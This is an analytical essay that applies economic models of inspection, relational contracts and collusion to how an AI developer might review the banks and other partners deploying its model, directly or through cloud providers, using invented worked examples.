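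High penalties are a cheap substitute for frequent reviews. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, restate a standard result that under certain conditions the best fine takes an offender's entire wealth, because the authorities can then save money by catching fewer people. But they show that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally lower than the richest person's wealth.

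The main penalty for a deployment partner is usually losing access to the model. This hurts a bank much less if it can move its assistant to another developer's model within a week, so competition between developers forces each to review more often. A start-up that could close and reopen under another name has even less to lose, so it may need more frequent reviews than the bank even though it sends far less traffic.

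Some evidence suggests that people respond to both parts of the rule. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught went up. A company may respond less, because drivers pay their own fines, whereas the bank's product team may save money by skipping checks while the penalty comes out of someone else's budget.

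The rule also covers only the partner's own carelessness. A thief who uses the bank's stolen key doesn't care if the bank loses its assistant, so the rule can't deter him and reviewers have to catch him.

If the developer skips reviews and punishes partners only after something goes wrong, partners may still profit from carelessness. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) considers an agent who loses her payment if an inspection or an accident reveals that she skipped safety precautions. Suppose the precautions cost $100,000, the payment is $1 million, and carelessness leads to an accident 1% of the time. Without inspections, carelessness saves her $100,000 and costs her $10,000 on average. If inspections always reveal the truth, she takes the precautions only when the chance of an inspection is at least 9.1%.

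Fallah and Jordan prove that if accidents are rare enough, no contract that pays the agent a share of the reward, even all of it, will make her careful without inspections. This is a strong argument for reviewing partners whose possible failures are rare and severe, since a bank that has gone five years without an incident may just have been lucky.

A larger payment reduces the need for inspections because the agent has more to lose. Anthropic could therefore give careful partners a discount that they forfeit if a review goes badly.

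Fallah and Jordan also look at a principal with too few inspectors to inspect every agent. In their case study, the agents are identical except that some cost more to inspect, and the principal may skip many of the expensive ones and concentrate on the rest. An agent can then avoid inspection by making it harder. For example, a bank that scattered its logs across ten incompatible systems would be reviewed less often. Anthropic could remove the incentive to do this by charging partners for the extra work they cause.

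### Whether partners believe the promise

Suppose Anthropic announces that it will review one partner in five each year, chosen at random, and the penalty for carelessness is high enough that every partner is careful. Anthropic then spends $20,000 on each review and finds no problems, so a manager who needs to cut costs will be tempted to cancel some reviews. Partners who expect this have no reason to stay careful.

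If Anthropic can't commit itself to reviewing, it will keep doing so only while enough partners are careless to make reviews worthwhile. Say that catching a careless partner is worth $400,000 to Anthropic and that a review still succeeds half the time. Reviewing a careless partner is then worth $200,000 on average, so reviews cover their $20,000 cost only if at least 10% of partners are careless. If fewer were, Anthropic would stop reviewing and more would become careless. The share of careless partners therefore settles at about 10%. A higher penalty for partners would let Anthropic review less often but would not lower that share. It would fall if reviews were cheaper or more accurate, or if undiscovered misuse cost Anthropic more.

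*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies the contracts a principal should write when she cannot commit in advance to auditing. These contracts have to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. In Khalil's model, being unable to commit leads to more frequent audits, which cost the principal money, and to less compliance.

A binding promise creates a different problem when the buyer pays a bonus for passing an inspection. Saig and colleagues point out that she can inspect half as often and double the bonus, which halves her spending on inspections and leaves the provider's expected income unchanged. She can repeat this indefinitely, but the bonus would become too large for any real buyer to afford and too rare for any cautious provider to accept.

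Saig and colleagues find that a sensible best contract exists if inspection can only reduce the payment. Developers treat partners in much the same way, since partners can lose access after a bad review but rarely earn anything from a good one. A best contract also exists if the buyer cannot commit to an inspection frequency, although she must be indifferent between inspecting and not at the chosen frequency.

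Random inspection still saves money under these restrictions, but perhaps not much. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example, from an earlier version of the work, in which the best contract without randomness costs the principal 6.6. If inspection can only reduce the payment, inspecting with a probability of 62.5% lowers the cost to 6.375, a saving of about 3%. If the principal cannot commit, the best probability is 52.5% and the cost is 6.315, a saving of about 4%. The researchers do not know how large the savings could be in other cases.

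Anthropic could make its promise more believable by letting an outsider choose which partners to review and publishing how many reviews it completed, or by delegating the reviews to someone else. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that gives a manager control of income tax audit policy, and pays him according to publicly observable totals, can do as well as if it could bind itself fully. It can't do as well if it keeps control and promises to meet the same totals itself.

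This is an argument for delegation even with only one developer and no repeated work to save. If Anthropic paid AWS for each completed review, AWS would have a reason to keep reviewing even when it found nothing. But AWS could earn the same fee by reading carelessly, and the partner might persuade it to overlook problems. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that an auditor can be completely useless if its independence is easy enough to compromise.

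### Comparing the structures

The yearly cost of any arrangement is R + M × L. R is everything spent or lost on reviewing, including the cost of keeping the reviewer honest. M is the expected number of serious misuse cases that get through, including those that happen because partners did not fear being caught. L is the average loss from one such case. Two arrangements cost the same when L equals the difference in their review costs divided by the difference in the number of cases they are expected to miss.

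The table continues the example of three developers and 100 partners. All the numbers are invented, and money is in millions of dollars a year. Five partners refuse direct review and one refuses the intermediary, and each refusal costs $600,000 in lost profit.

| | Direct review | Intermediary | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Delay and false alarms | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
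| Keeping the reviewer honest | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lost business | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Total cost of review** | **10.0** | **6.0** | **2.4** |
| Serious cases missed | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 0.3 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 0.8 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 2.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 30.4 |

Direct review costs $4 million more than the intermediary and misses four fewer cases, so it is the cheapest option when a missed case costs more than $1 million. The intermediary is cheapest between $600,000 and $1 million, and self-review is cheapest below $600,000. On these numbers, a bank whose assistant can only answer account queries could probably review itself, while a partner whose agents can break into computer networks should expect the developer to review it directly.

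The break-even point depends heavily on how many cases each reviewer misses, which is also the number that developers and cloud providers know least about. If the intermediary missed six cases instead of eight, direct review would be worth its extra cost only if a missed case cost at least $2 million. If the intermediary missed only four, direct review would never be worth it.

The cheapest choice also depends on whose costs count. When a partner moves to another developer, Anthropic loses business, but the public may not lose anything if the partner can do the same work there. Without the row for lost business, the intermediary is never the cheapest choice in this example, and the cheapest choice changes directly from self-review to direct review at about $460,000.

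Developers may also bear only part of the harm, since the victims of fraud are usually other people. A developer that paid every cost in the table but bore only a tenth of the losses from misuse would choose direct review over the intermediary only if a missed case did at least $10 million of harm.

Failures that hit many partners at once need a separate estimate. A flaw that causes 100 frauds once every 50 years adds as much to the yearly average as two frauds every year. But 100 frauds in the same week could overwhelm the banks' fraud teams, so each would probably do more damage. Reviewing partners more often would do little to prevent this, because the flaw is in the model and only the developer can fix it.

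## Predicting whether a manager gets more care from the partner

How much misuse gets through depends partly on how careful the partner is before any review, and the partner's care may change when a manager, such as a cloud provider, handles the relationship. Economists have modelled a similar choice for firms that let a purchasing manager deal with a supplier. They found that a manager who takes secret favours from the supplier can sometimes get better work from the supplier than the firm could by dealing with it directly.

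### When the principal deals with the agent herself

A court can check whether the bank kept the logs its contract requires. But it would struggle to decide whether the bank's staff thought hard enough about an odd conversation, so that kind of care depends on a relational contract.

*Managing Relational Contracts* (Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2018) starts from a model that the economist Jonathan Levin published in 2003. A principal and an agent deal with each other repeatedly, in periods that could be months or years. In each period the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that his work turns out well. Good work is worth y to the principal and bad work is worth nothing. Effort costs the agent c(e), and each extra bit costs more than the one before. The principal can see how the work turned out but not how hard the agent tried.

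She can motivate him by promising a reward for good work. He then adds effort until its marginal cost to him, c′(e), equals the reward, so an effort of e requires a reward of c′(e). The best effort for the two of them together satisfies c′(e) = y.

No court will make her pay the reward. Once she has the good work she could keep the money, and the agent would stop trying. She will pay only if the relationship is worth more to her than the reward. It produces ey − c(e) − u in each period, where u is what the agent could earn elsewhere. The next period counts δ times as much as the present one, the period after that δ² times as much, and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The limit on effort is therefore

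c′(e) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (ey − c(e) − u)

The left side is the reward and the right side is the value of all future dealings. Part of the reward can be a penalty that the agent pays after bad work, in which case he must also want the relationship to continue. The formula compares both sides' combined temptation to break their word with their combined loss from doing so.

In Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis's example, c(e) is 0.54e², y is 0.85 and u is 0.0015. The marginal cost of effort is therefore 1.08e, and the best effort is 0.79. If δ is 0.60, the future counts 1.5 times as much as one period. The best effort would require a reward of 0.85, but future dealings would be worth only 0.50, so the agent would not believe the promise. The highest effort that satisfies the formula is 0.23, where the reward and the value of future dealings are both about 0.25. If δ is 0.75, the future counts three times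 as much as one period, and the principal can get the best effort.

For a developer and a bank, δ would be high if both expected to work together for years and low if the bank might switch to another model next spring. In a direct relationship, a higher δ never reduces care.

### Adding a manager

Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis add a manager who deals with the agent on the principal's behalf. She receives a share α of the profit, and the principal gets the rest. Profit is what remains after paying the agent, so the manager bears only a share α of his price. In the example α is 0.67, so a price of 0.39 costs the manager 0.26 and the principal 0.13. The principal also caps the price, here at 0.39.

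The agent can give the manager a *side payment*, meaning anything of value that passes between them without the principal's knowledge or consent. It might be a bribe, a share of the price handed back in cash (a kickback), or a favour. Nobody can enforce the price or the side payment in court, so each depends on the relationship between manager and agent. Every period runs in the same order:

1. The manager proposes a price for good work, a price for bad work, and the side payments that go with each.
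2. The agent accepts or refuses. If he refuses, their cooperation ends for good.
3. If he accepts, he chooses his effort. He may make part of the side payment before anyone knows how the work has turned out.
4. The manager and the agent see whether the work is good or bad. The principal does not.
5. The manager pays the price, or breaks her promise.
6. The agent makes the rest of the side payment, or breaks his.

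The manager can now reward good work with a higher price or a smaller kickback. An agent who gets 0.39 either way, but hands back 0.30 after bad work and nothing after good work, has the same incentive to try as one whose price is 0.30 higher after good work than after bad.

### How a kickback can make a promise believable

Suppose the relationship is weak and the agent has just done good work, for which the manager promised him 0.39. Paying him costs her only 0.26, and if she refuses, he will withhold the kickback he was about to pay and she will lose the later ones. A principal dealing with him directly would have to pay the whole 0.39 and would get no kickback. The agent therefore has more reason to believe the manager than the principal, so he works harder for her.

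There is some evidence that suppliers use kickbacks in this way. An earlier version of the paper, *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (2017), describes a supplier that let its client hold back roughly 20% of the contract price until the client was satisfied with the quality. The supplier paid the kickback only after receiving full payment. This shows that the supplier used the kickback to make sure it was paid, but not that the goods were better as a result.

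The main example in the paper is the American clothing retailer Aéropostale. Its chief merchandising manager, Christopher Finazzo, took more than $25 million in kickbacks from a supplier called South Bay, and a jury convicted both of fraud in 2013. South Bay had also done things its contract did not require, such as holding stock so that Aéropostale could print new styles quickly. In 2017 an appeals court ordered a new calculation of what the two owed Aéropostale. The judge thought Aéropostale might have lost nothing from the scheme, because it may have lowered South Bay's costs, but he did not find that Aéropostale had gained from it.

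### How a strong relationship can reduce care

If the manager and the agent trust each other more, she can rely on him to hand over a large kickback even after bad work. She can then pay him the full price every time. The principal bears a third of each payment, so the more often the manager pays the full price, the more money she and the agent can share.

When bad work earns the same price as good work, the manager and the agent settle on less effort, because each success is worth less to them. When only good work earned the price, a success brought them 0.70 in total, with 0.57 from the manager's share of its value and 0.13 from the principal. Now it brings them only the 0.57. The agent still has a reason to try, because he pays a smaller kickback after good work.

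Something like this seems to have happened at Aéropostale. In 2005 and 2006, South Bay's delays cost the retailer about $1.8 million in lost sales, and a product manager suggested asking South Bay for discounts to make up for them. Finazzo refused. Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis presume he knew discounts would reduce his future kickbacks.

They also cite writing on *guanxi*, the informal ties of trust through which many firms in China do business. Some firms deliberately hire purchasing staff who have such ties because they make dealings between companies smoother. But one business writer warns that very strong ties can divide the staff's loyalties, and he suggests rotating them. Both practices are consistent with the model, in which trust first raises quality and then lowers it, but neither shows at what point trust becomes harmful.

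This fall in care depends on the manager not being able to see effort. If she could, she would tie the price and the side payment to effort, and a stronger relationship would never reduce effort. A cloud provider that can observe some of a partner's precautions may therefore have less of this problem than a purchasing manager who sees only the finished goods. The provider can see from traffic what the bank's customers typed, but not whether the bank's staff followed up.

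### The example worked through

The condition for a managed relationship comes from adding two temptations together. After good work the manager is tempted to keep her share of the price, though she would then lose the kickback. After bad work the agent is tempted not to pay the kickback. If p is the price for good work and q the price for bad work, the two will keep their promises only if

c′(e) + αp − (p − q) ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × g

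where g is what the relationship is worth to the manager and the agent in each period:

g = αey + (1 − α)(ep + (1 − e)q) − c(e) − u

The middle part of g is the principal's share of the average price, which is money the pair take from her. They choose the prices and effort that make g as large as the condition allows.

At δ = 0.60 they set the price for good work at the cap of 0.39 and pay nothing for bad work. The left side is then 1.08e + 0.26 − 0.39, or 1.08e − 0.13. The right side is 1.5 × (0.57e + 0.13e − 0.54e² − 0.0015). The two sides are equal, at about 0.28, when e is 0.38. That effort needs a reward of about 0.405, of which 0.39 comes from the price and 0.015 from a smaller kickback. The principal could get an effort of only 0.23 by herself.

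Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis give their results as graphs. The table below comes from solving their equations for four values of δ. The figures for direct profit are for the case where the principal pays the agent only enough to keep him from leaving.

| δ | Effort, direct | Effort, managed | Price for bad work | Principal's profit, direct | Principal's profit, managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
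| 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The manager gets more effort than the principal would until δ reaches about 0.645. As δ rises from 0.65 to 0.70, the price for bad work goes from almost nothing to almost the full cap, and effort under the manager falls by more than a third. At 0.70, the agent's work is worth 0.25 on average but his price is about 0.39, so the principal loses money. The manager bears a share of the loss, but she makes up for it in kickbacks.

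Above 0.70, managed effort rises again because a stronger relationship lets the pair vary the kickback more. Effort stops rising at 0.53, however strong the relationship becomes, because the manager receives only 67% of the value of good work and has no reason to pay for more effort.

The principal earns less with the manager in every row of the table, even at δ = 0.60, where the agent works much harder. She gives up two-thirds of the profit, and the extra effort is not worth that much to her. More care from the agent therefore doesn't necessarily make the principal better off, and a principal who wants only profit may sensibly choose the arrangement with less care.

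Policies against collusion often weaken the relationship between manager and agent, for example by moving staff or inviting more competition. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Managing Relational Contracts* (2018), a summary of the research, such a policy can both reduce corruption and improve the work, but in other cases it damages a relationship that was producing good work. Both cases appear in the table, where lowering δ from 0.70 to 0.65 raises managed effort from 0.30 to 0.47, and lowering it again to 0.60 reduces effort to 0.38.

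### When the principal chooses the share and the cap

So far the share and the cap have been fixed, as they might be if the principal uses one standard contract for many relationships. If she can set them for each relationship, she always sets them so that the manager pays nothing for bad work.

Giving the manager a smaller share leaves more profit for the principal. It also makes the manager's promises more believable, because she bears less of the price. But a manager with too small a share will pay for bad work in exchange for kickbacks, and one with no share has no reason to ask for effort. The principal therefore wants a manager whose interests partly match the principal's. A perfect match would require the principal to give up a good deal of profit for extra effort that, near the best level, is worth hardly more than it costs.

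The right combination depends on how strong the relationship is. In the example, the principal needs no cap when δ is below 0.58, since the manager cannot credibly promise a high price. As δ rises above 0.58, the principal gives the manager a larger share and lowers the cap. Above 0.74, the principal sets the cap at zero, and the manager has to reward good work with her own money. The paper cites the investment bank First Boston, where at least one manager paid staff with his own money after the owner, Credit Suisse, limited bonuses.

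Even with the best possible terms, delegating raises the principal's profit only when the relationship is weak. At δ = 0.578, she can get an effort of only 0.08 by herself, compared with 0.32 through a manager, but delegating raises her profit only from 0.062 to 0.066. At δ = 0.58, she already earns more by dealing with the agent directly. When δ is above about 0.84, the best terms give the manager half the profit, and both effort and the principal's profit are about half what they would be without a manager.

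Delegation looks better if the manager can pay the principal an upfront fee for the right to run the relationship. The principal then collects in advance what she expects the manager to gain, and a manager who gets more effort from the partner is also more profitable for her. But when promises are hard to keep, the principal does best to retain part of the profit share, because a manager who bore the full price would be as tempted to break promises as the principal is.

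### When side payments are costly

A kickback may be worth less to the manager than it costs the agent, because they may have to disguise it or risk punishment if someone finds out. If she receives only a fraction κ of what he gives up, she behaves exactly as if she received all of it and her share of the profit were α/κ instead of α.

Suppose the manager receives 80 cents of each dollar of side payments. Her share of 0.67 then has the same effect as a share of 0.84 would have if she received side payments in full. With 0.84 in place of 0.67 and everything else in the example unchanged, managed effort at δ = 0.70 rises from 0.30 to 0.65, because the manager has less to gain from paying for bad work and stops doing it. At δ = 0.60, effort falls from 0.38 to 0.28, because the kickbacks were making her promises believable and are now worth less to her.

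The principal can avoid that loss if she can change the manager's share. By cutting it from 0.67 to 0.54, which is 80% of the old share, she gets the same effort and keeps more of the profit. Costly side payments therefore make delegation more attractive to a principal who can adjust the share. In the extreme case where side payments are impossible, she can give the manager no share and still get the best effort. The manager would then have no reason to break a promise to the agent, because the manager would bear none of the price.

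The result that kickbacks can help does not mean a developer should tolerate them. They are often illegal, and a principal with more ways to pay can replace them. The 2017 version of the paper finds that open payments to the manager can sometimes have the same effect. For example, a developer could pay a cloud provider a commission for each partner that stays in good standing, so the provider would lose income if it treated a careful partner unfairly.

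### A cloud provider as the manager

Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis wrote about suppliers, employees and public officials, so we have to adapt their model somewhat to apply it to AI, and what we conclude is an inference from their results.

| In the model | For a cloud provider managing a bank for a developer |
|---|---|
| Effort, e | The bank's care in screening customers and following up odd conversations |
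| Good or bad work | A period without serious misuse, or with it |
| Value of good work, y | What the developer gains when the bank causes no serious misuse |
| Price | A discount or lenient treatment that the provider gives the bank, partly at the developer's expense |
| Cap | The most the provider may give without asking the developer |
| Manager's share, α | How much of the gain from care, and of the cost of favours, falls on the provider |
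| Side payment | Extra business that the bank gives the provider |
| Outside option, u | What the bank could earn by using another model |

The price needs the most adjustment, because in the model the principal pays the agent, whereas a bank pays for the AI it uses. But suppose that AWS could give the bank a discount on Claude after a year without serious misuse, and that AWS and Anthropic shared the cost. If the relationship between AWS and the bank were weak, the bank might doubt that it would ever get the discount. AWS would have more reason to keep its word if the bank planned to move its data storage to AWS afterwards. If the relationship were strong, AWS might give the discount after a bad year too, and Anthropic would be helping to pay for a favour that won AWS the storage business.

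Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis also consider such favours in a second version of their model, where the agent divides his effort between work for the principal and work that benefits only the manager. When promises are hard to keep, the agent may do more for the principal if the manager cares less about that work, because the manager wants to keep the relationship going for the sake of the favours.

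A provider's share may consist largely of things other than profit, such as its reputation or a wish to avoid helping criminals. The paper treats public officials similarly, with α standing for how much they care about the government's goal. A principal does not have to pay for this concern, so delegating to a provider that already worries about misuse is cheaper than delegating to one that needs a large share of the profit before it will worry.

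The model gives everyone the same δ, but a bank that runs most of its computing on AWS probably has a stronger relationship with AWS than with any developer. The right comparison is then between different rows of the table. If δ were 0.60 between Anthropic and the bank and 0.75 between AWS and the bank, the bank's effort would be 0.23 if Anthropic dealt with it directly and 0.53 if AWS managed it. The bank would take more care under AWS even though AWS also rewarded it after bad years. Anthropic's profit would fall from 0.16 to 0.02 under AWS, so Anthropic's choice would depend on how much it valued the bank's care beyond the effect on its own profit.

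Nobody outside these companies can put a reliable number on δ. In the example, a difference of one or two hundredths in δ can change which arrangement is best, and no estimate could come close to that precision. A developer could still find out whether the provider sells the partner much else, and whether the provider can do the partner favours at the developer's expense. If both are true, extra trust is more likely to reduce care.

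### Where the model fits badly

The principal in the model sets the terms and then sees nothing and does nothing. This is closest to the arrangement on Amazon Bedrock in September 2026, when Anthropic saw none of the traffic. Even then, Anthropic could act on its own, as it had in June, and under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it also receives alerts. A developer that receives alerts could lower the cap for a provider whose partners kept triggering them, which would make collusion harder than it is in the model.

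To learn whether the provider was protecting a careless bank, Anthropic would need facts about that bank. In an appendix, Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis let the principal observe the combined results of many agents, with some random error. Their main results still hold if the manager alone shares in the profit, because the total does not show which agent did badly. An annual count of incidents across all of a provider's customers would have the same weakness.

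Courts enforce more of a contract in practice than in the model. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine outside enforcement with self-enforcement. A developer's contract with a provider can give the developer a right to records or set a fixed penalty for late reports, and neither depends on trust. The model applies only to the care that no court could measure. If that share of care is small, δ matters less to the choice of structure.

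The model also assumes that everyone knows what the relationship is worth. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies a principal who knows better than the agent what she could get elsewhere. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate her alternatives so that the agent believes promises she then breaks. A developer that was secretly planning to drop its smaller partners would have the same reason to talk about long-term commitment. Partners who suspected this would take less care than the formula allows, and a provider with the same private knowledge would face the same doubts.

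Good and bad work are also much easier to tell apart in the model than in AI oversight. Each period in the model has one outcome, which the manager and the agent both see. In AI oversight, a bank may stop most fraud but ignore stolen access keys, and AWS sees only the misuse that its software or staff detect. If AWS rewards the bank for a year without flags, the bank has a reason to work on whatever sets off flags and neglect the rest. It could even gain by making misuse harder to detect, a kind of effort the model leaves out.

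The model also leaves out rare disasters. Its worst outcome is work that is worth nothing, and the agent's effort strongly affects how often that happens. Suppose instead that precautions cost a bank $100,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. They change the outcome in only nine years out of a thousand, so they are worth taking only if the bank gains at least $11 million from each year without a disaster. If the relationship is worth $2 million a year to both sides together and δ is 0.75, all future dealings are worth only $6 million, so a promise of $11 million is not believable. Whether the developer or the cloud provider manages the relationship, someone has to inspect the precautions, as in Fallah and Jordan's model of rare accidents, unless the bank could pay a very large court-enforced penalty.

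## Checking what the intermediary gains by looking away

An inspection of the bank's precautions helps Anthropic only if the inspector reports what it finds. A cloud provider that earns money from the bank loses some of that money if it reports unfavorably. Economists who study *collusion*, in which a manager and an agent act together against the principal's interest, have worked out how much a principal must offer to make honest reporting worthwhile.

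### Evidence that a manager can hide

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), Tirole set out the model that most later work builds on. A principal employs an agent and a supervisor. The agent's results depend on his effort and on how easy the job is. If the job is easy, he can produce a good result without trying hard, so he wants the principal to think it is difficult.

The manager sometimes finds proof that the job is easy and sometimes finds nothing. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it. Events run in this order:

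1. The principal offers contracts in which pay depends on the result and on the manager's report.
2. The agent learns how easy the job is, and the manager either finds proof or does not. The agent knows what she found.
3. The agent may offer the manager a side payment for her silence.
4. The agent works, the manager reports, and the principal pays them both.

Suppose the agent saves G if the manager hides her proof. He would pay her up to G to hide it, so the principal must pay her at least G more for reporting proof than for reporting nothing. If G is $100 and the principal pays her only $60 extra for proof, the agent can offer her $80 to hide it. That leaves them each $20 better off, at the principal's expense. Tirole concluded that such collusion can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication inside an organisation.

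Side payments have no offsetting benefit in this model. In Troya Martinez and Wren-Lewis's model, they could raise the agent's effort by making the manager's promises believable, but here the contracts are enforceable, so the promises are already believable.

### A cloud provider's margin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank spends $2 million a year on Claude through AWS and that AWS keeps a 20% margin, or $400,000. AWS's reviewers discover that the bank's product team has ignored months of warnings about customers who use the assistant to write scam emails. If AWS reports this, Anthropic will suspend the bank for six months. The suspension would cost AWS $200,000 in margin and the bank $600,000 in profit.

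The bank could offer AWS something for its silence, such as moving its data storage there. If AWS gains 50 cents for every dollar the bank gives up, the bank's best offer is worth $300,000 to AWS. AWS does better by reporting only if

r ≥ m + κG

where r is what AWS earns by reporting rather than staying silent, m is the margin it loses, G is what silence saves the bank, and κ is the fraction of a side payment that reaches AWS. In this example r has to be at least $500,000.

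AWS gains the first $200,000 of that by staying silent, even if the bank offers it nothing and does not know about the discovery. A provider with strict rules against accepting favours would still have this reason to look away.

Anthropic could remove that part by paying AWS its usual margin during any suspension that follows from AWS's own report. The reward would then need to be only $300,000. Anthropic could also arrange *back-checks*, repeat inspections of a sample of cases, made to test the first inspector. If a back-check exposes a hidden case with probability b, and AWS then pays a penalty P, the condition becomes

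r + bP ≥ m + κG.

With a 20% chance of exposure and no reward, the penalty has to be $2.5 million, more than six years of AWS's margin on this bank. A contract could set such a penalty. Anthropic could instead threaten to withdraw its models from AWS altogether, but it would lose so many sales by doing so that AWS might not believe the threat.

A milder sanction for the bank also reduces the reward AWS needs to report honestly. If Anthropic suspended the bank for one month instead of six, AWS would lose about $33,000 of margin and the bank's best offer would be worth $50,000 to AWS, so a reward of about $83,000 would be enough. But the bank would have less reason to be careful, so AWS would have to review it more often. The standard advice to combine high penalties with few reviews works much less well when the reviewer can be bribed, because a higher penalty also raises what the partner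 will pay for silence.

A large reward need not be expensive on average. If AWS finds a serious case at 2% of its partners each year, a reward of $500,000 per case costs Anthropic an average of $10,000 per partner per year. Anthropic could recover this by charging AWS a yearly fee of the same amount for each partner. AWS has enough partners to absorb the variation from year to year, but a small auditing firm might not survive two years without a finding.

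The greater danger is that AWS would report innocent customers to collect the reward. Tirole rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge proof. A transcript is fairly good proof of what someone typed, but deciding whether it shows misuse often takes judgment. A bank's security testers can look like criminals, and a provider that earns $500,000 for each criminal it reports has little reason to ask the bank who they are. Someone other than the provider should therefore confirm a case before Anthropic pays for it.

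AWS can also skip the review, so that it has no findings to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the manager to stop monitoring him. If a review costs k and has a chance s of finding something, the manager spends k/s on average for each discovery, and the reward has to cover this too. A $20,000 review that finds a serious problem 5% of the time adds $400,000 to the reward. A $200 automated scan that is just as likely to find one adds only $4,000. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. It is therefore a smaller worry when software scans traffic than when staff have to read conversations carefully.

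### When delegation pays despite collusion

A principal who monitors an agent herself also has a conflict of interest. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares a principal who monitors the agent with one who employs a manager to do it. Both use the same monitoring technology, only the monitor sees the result, and neither can promise in advance to monitor. Strausz finds that delegation is profitable.

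A principal that uses a manager to monitor the agent can set the manager's incentives separately from the agent's. Suppose the bank receives a $50,000 credit each year unless a review finds carelessness. If Anthropic does the reviews, it keeps the $50,000 when it finds fault, so it cannot change the bank's incentive to be careful without also changing its own incentive to find fault. If AWS does the reviews, Anthropic can leave the credit at $50,000 and choose a different reward for AWS.

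Delegation also makes some promises believable. If only Anthropic sees the results of a review, it can save $50,000 by claiming that the bank failed, and a bank that expects this has little reason to be careful. AWS does not pay the credit, so it has no such reason to lie. But the bank may offer AWS part of the credit in return for a good report, which limits how large the credit can be. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1995), the discussion paper that preceded the article, concludes that delegation is still the better choice even with collusion.

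Both advantages depend on the manager being able to see as much as the principal could. AWS has the bank's traffic but may not recognise a new way of tricking Claude that Anthropic might catch. The advantages also matter less if Anthropic can commit itself in another way, for example by letting an outsider choose which partners it reviews.

A developer that delegates oversight must also decide whether to keep its own contract with the partner. Anthropic has such a contract with a bank that uses Claude on Bedrock. When a bank buys an AI agent from the software supplier FIS, Anthropic could leave the terms to FIS. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) find conditions under which a principal does equally well whether it contracts with the supervised party itself or leaves that to the intermediary. The intermediary in their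 model has no proof about that party, only an impression, which it can misreport.

An example with invented values shows how the model works. A contractor's cost is equally likely to be $1 or $2 a unit, and only he knows which. The manager and the contractor both see a sign of his cost that is right 80% of the time. A contractor with low costs can claim high ones and pocket $1 on every unit, so the principal has to leave him that much profit to make honesty worthwhile. She limits this profit by ordering less from a contractor who claims high costs, especially when the sign suggests low costs.

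If the first unit is worth about $10 to the buyer and each further unit is worth $1 less, she orders 4 units from a contractor who claims high costs when the sign suggests low costs, and 7.75 units when it suggests high costs. A low-cost contractor therefore earns $4 in the first case and $7.75 in the second. He would pay the manager up to $3.75 to misreport the sign, so the manager has to earn at least $3.75 for reporting it correctly.

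If the manager does not mind risk, this costs the principal nothing on average. When the manager reports a sign of low costs, she receives $3.75 if costs are low, which happens 80% of the time, and pays $15 if they are high, so her expected gain and expected loss are both $3. A manager who dislikes risk would want compensation for this gamble. The principal then does better to bring the two orders closer, which reduces what the contractor can offer, much as a shorter suspension did for the bank.

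A principal who contracts directly with the agent can make it more attractive for him to refuse a secret deal with the manager. But the manager does not know the agent's exact costs either, and when she designs a secret deal, she tries to keep his share small. This haggling leads the two of them to choose lies that do not maximize their joint profit, which benefits the principal. If the principal improves what the agent gets by refusing, the manager has less room to haggle, and the pair collude more efficiently. Contracting directly therefore gives the principal no advantage, and she loses nothing by leaving the agent's contract to the manager.

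This also means a better-informed manager is not always more useful. A manager who knew the agent's costs exactly could act with him as if they were one firm, and her reports would be worthless. An impression unrelated to his costs would also be worthless, so the best accuracy lies somewhere in between. Self-review is close to the first extreme, because the reviewers work for the bank and know it very well.

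The equivalence holds under fairly narrow conditions. The agent has only two possible cost levels, the manager has some bargaining power and can pay the $15 when the contract requires it, and the two can rely on each other to carry out their secret deal. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues cite work by McAfee and McMillan, and by Laffont and Martimort, showing that delegation can cost the principal money when the manager's losses are limited. In a model by Celik, where the manager learns which group the agent's cost level falls in, the principal can do strictly better by contracting with both the manager and the agent.

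Hidden costs are also a different problem from hidden carelessness. The closest match for the bank is probably a paper by Baliga and Sjöström. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues describe it as finding a similar equivalence when the principal can't see the agent's effort and the people she employs can lose only a limited amount. All of these results compare ways of writing contracts, and the principal in them never inspects the manager's work, so none of them shows that Anthropic can safely stop checking AWS.

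### The Gujarat experiment

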